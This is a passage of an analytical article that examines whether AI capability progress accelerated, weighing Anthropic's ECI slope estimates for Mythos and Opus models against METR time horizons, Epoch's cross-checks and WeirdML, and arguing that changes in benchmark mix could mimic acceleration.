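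The estimates favour a single shift. Mythos 5 came out two months after Mythos Preview and scored 2.4 points higher, almost exactly what the old pace of 13.6 points a year would produce. A doubled pace would have produced about 4.7 points. But these predictions differ by only 2.3 points, and Mythos 5's interval runs from 157.3 to 165.4, so the result is weaker evidence against a doubling than Anthropic's wording suggests.

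Models outside the Mythos line have not all stayed on the old trend. On a reduced set of 11 evaluations, Anthropic scored Claude Opus 4.8 at 155.5, between Opus 4.7 at 154.1 and Mythos Preview at 158.3. It describes both Opus models as on the old trend. Claude Opus 5 then scored 162.1, with an interval from 158.0 to 167.3, making it the first Opus model above the trend. Anthropic doesn't interpret this as a further change of slope but says the evidence is not conclusive.

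Neither Opus 4.7 nor Opus 4.8 affected the slope ratio, because Anthropic counts only models that advance its own record. A series of releases on the old trend would therefore leave the reported ratio unchanged. Opus 5 has the highest estimate, but Anthropic left it out too because its score is statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5's.

Anthropic's jump also had no obvious effect on the pace of the field. The public ECI record rose at the usual 15 points a year between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5. A developer can catch up with or overtake its rivals without the overall record rising any faster.

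### Did progress really accelerate in 2024?

METR's time horizons appear to support an acceleration in 2024. Ho and colleagues note that the horizons' doubling time may have fallen from seven months to four that year, a 1.75-fold speedup. But the tests changed at about the same time as the models, which could explain the apparent acceleration in both series.

Many benchmarks released from 2024 onwards focus on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the skills that reasoning models improved most. In Epoch's fit, these newer benchmarks have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as older ones. One would expect this if the single ability measured by the scale had gradually shifted towards reasoning.

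Such a change can make the index accelerate even when no skill does. Suppose reasoning improves by a steady 15 points a year and general knowledge by a steady 8. If the early benchmarks depend 90% on knowledge and 10% on reasoning, and the later ones the reverse, the index will rise by 8.7 points a year at first and by 14.3 later, about 1.6 times as fast.

The fit's penalty on large parameter values, including slopes, could add to the effect. The newer benchmarks' slopes are about 1.5 times those of the older ones with the penalty and about twice without it. If the penalty makes the newer slopes too shallow, the fit exaggerates the gaps in ability between recent models to reproduce their scores. This would make recent progress look at most about a third faster relative to earlier progress (2/1.5), which is too little to produce a ratio of 1.95 by itself.

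METR's suite also combines two sets of tasks, one of very short computer tasks and one of longer ones. The leading models had solved most of the short tasks by about the time the trend steepened. Each additional 6 percentage points of total score corresponds to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. If the longer tasks discriminate more sharply, the same improvement in ability will raise the total score more once models reach them, and the horizon's growth will seem to accelerate.

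Long tasks should discriminate more sharply, since they usually require many steps to go right. But under the simple model of independent steps, the item curve of a long task is only about 1.4 times as steep as that of a single step, which would shorten a doubling time of seven months to five, not four.

Human completion times could account for more of the change. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI models barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. By Ho and colleagues' conversion, GPT-4's ability corresponds to a horizon of about 4 minutes and o1's to about 46, so the best models crossed most of this range between early 2023 and the end of 2024. Steady gains in ability would have lengthened horizons unusually fast during that period. This can't explain why horizons kept growing quickly well beyond 30 minutes, from 214 minutes for GPT-5 to 719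 for Claude Opus 4.6 in only six months.

### Epoch's cross-checks

Epoch compared the ECI trend with three other measures. METR's time horizons and an index built only from mathematics benchmarks also sped up in 2024, but WeirdML did not.

The two other measures that show an acceleration may have the same problem as the ECI. METR's suite joins short tasks to long ones. The mathematics index combines MATH Level 5, which dates from 2021, with OTIS Mock AIME and two parts of FrontierMath, and these three all appeared after the April 2024 break. The slope of MATH Level 5 is 30% to 40% lower than the slopes of the other three. An acceleration in all three series is therefore weaker confirmation than it would be if the tests had nothing in common.

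WeirdML is a single benchmark, so it avoids the problem of joining old benchmarks to new ones. If general ability had accelerated as the ECI suggests, the acceleration should be clear in WeirdML scores. Epoch's curve predicts that the record-setters' scores would rise by about 5 percentage points in the 15 months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and by about 37 in the next 14 months. WeirdML scores did not accelerate, which counts against a general speed-up. But a single benchmark may measure skills that improved at a different pace, and WeirdML's shallow slope makes each score a noisier measure of ability.

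Ho and colleagues' robustness checks don't resolve this either. Dropping benchmarks at random barely changed the average growth rate, but random removal leaves roughly the same mixture of old and new benchmarks. A better test would be to fit the scale separately to reasoning benchmarks and knowledge benchmarks, using models released before and after the break, and check whether each trend changes slope.

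A real change in reasoning and a change in the tests could both have contributed. Meng and colleagues found that later models, mainly OpenAI's, did better on hard programming problems than the models' other results predicted, which suggests that some skills did improve faster than others. Separating the two effects would require running more pre-2024 models on the newer benchmarks, which is now possible mainly for open-weight models.
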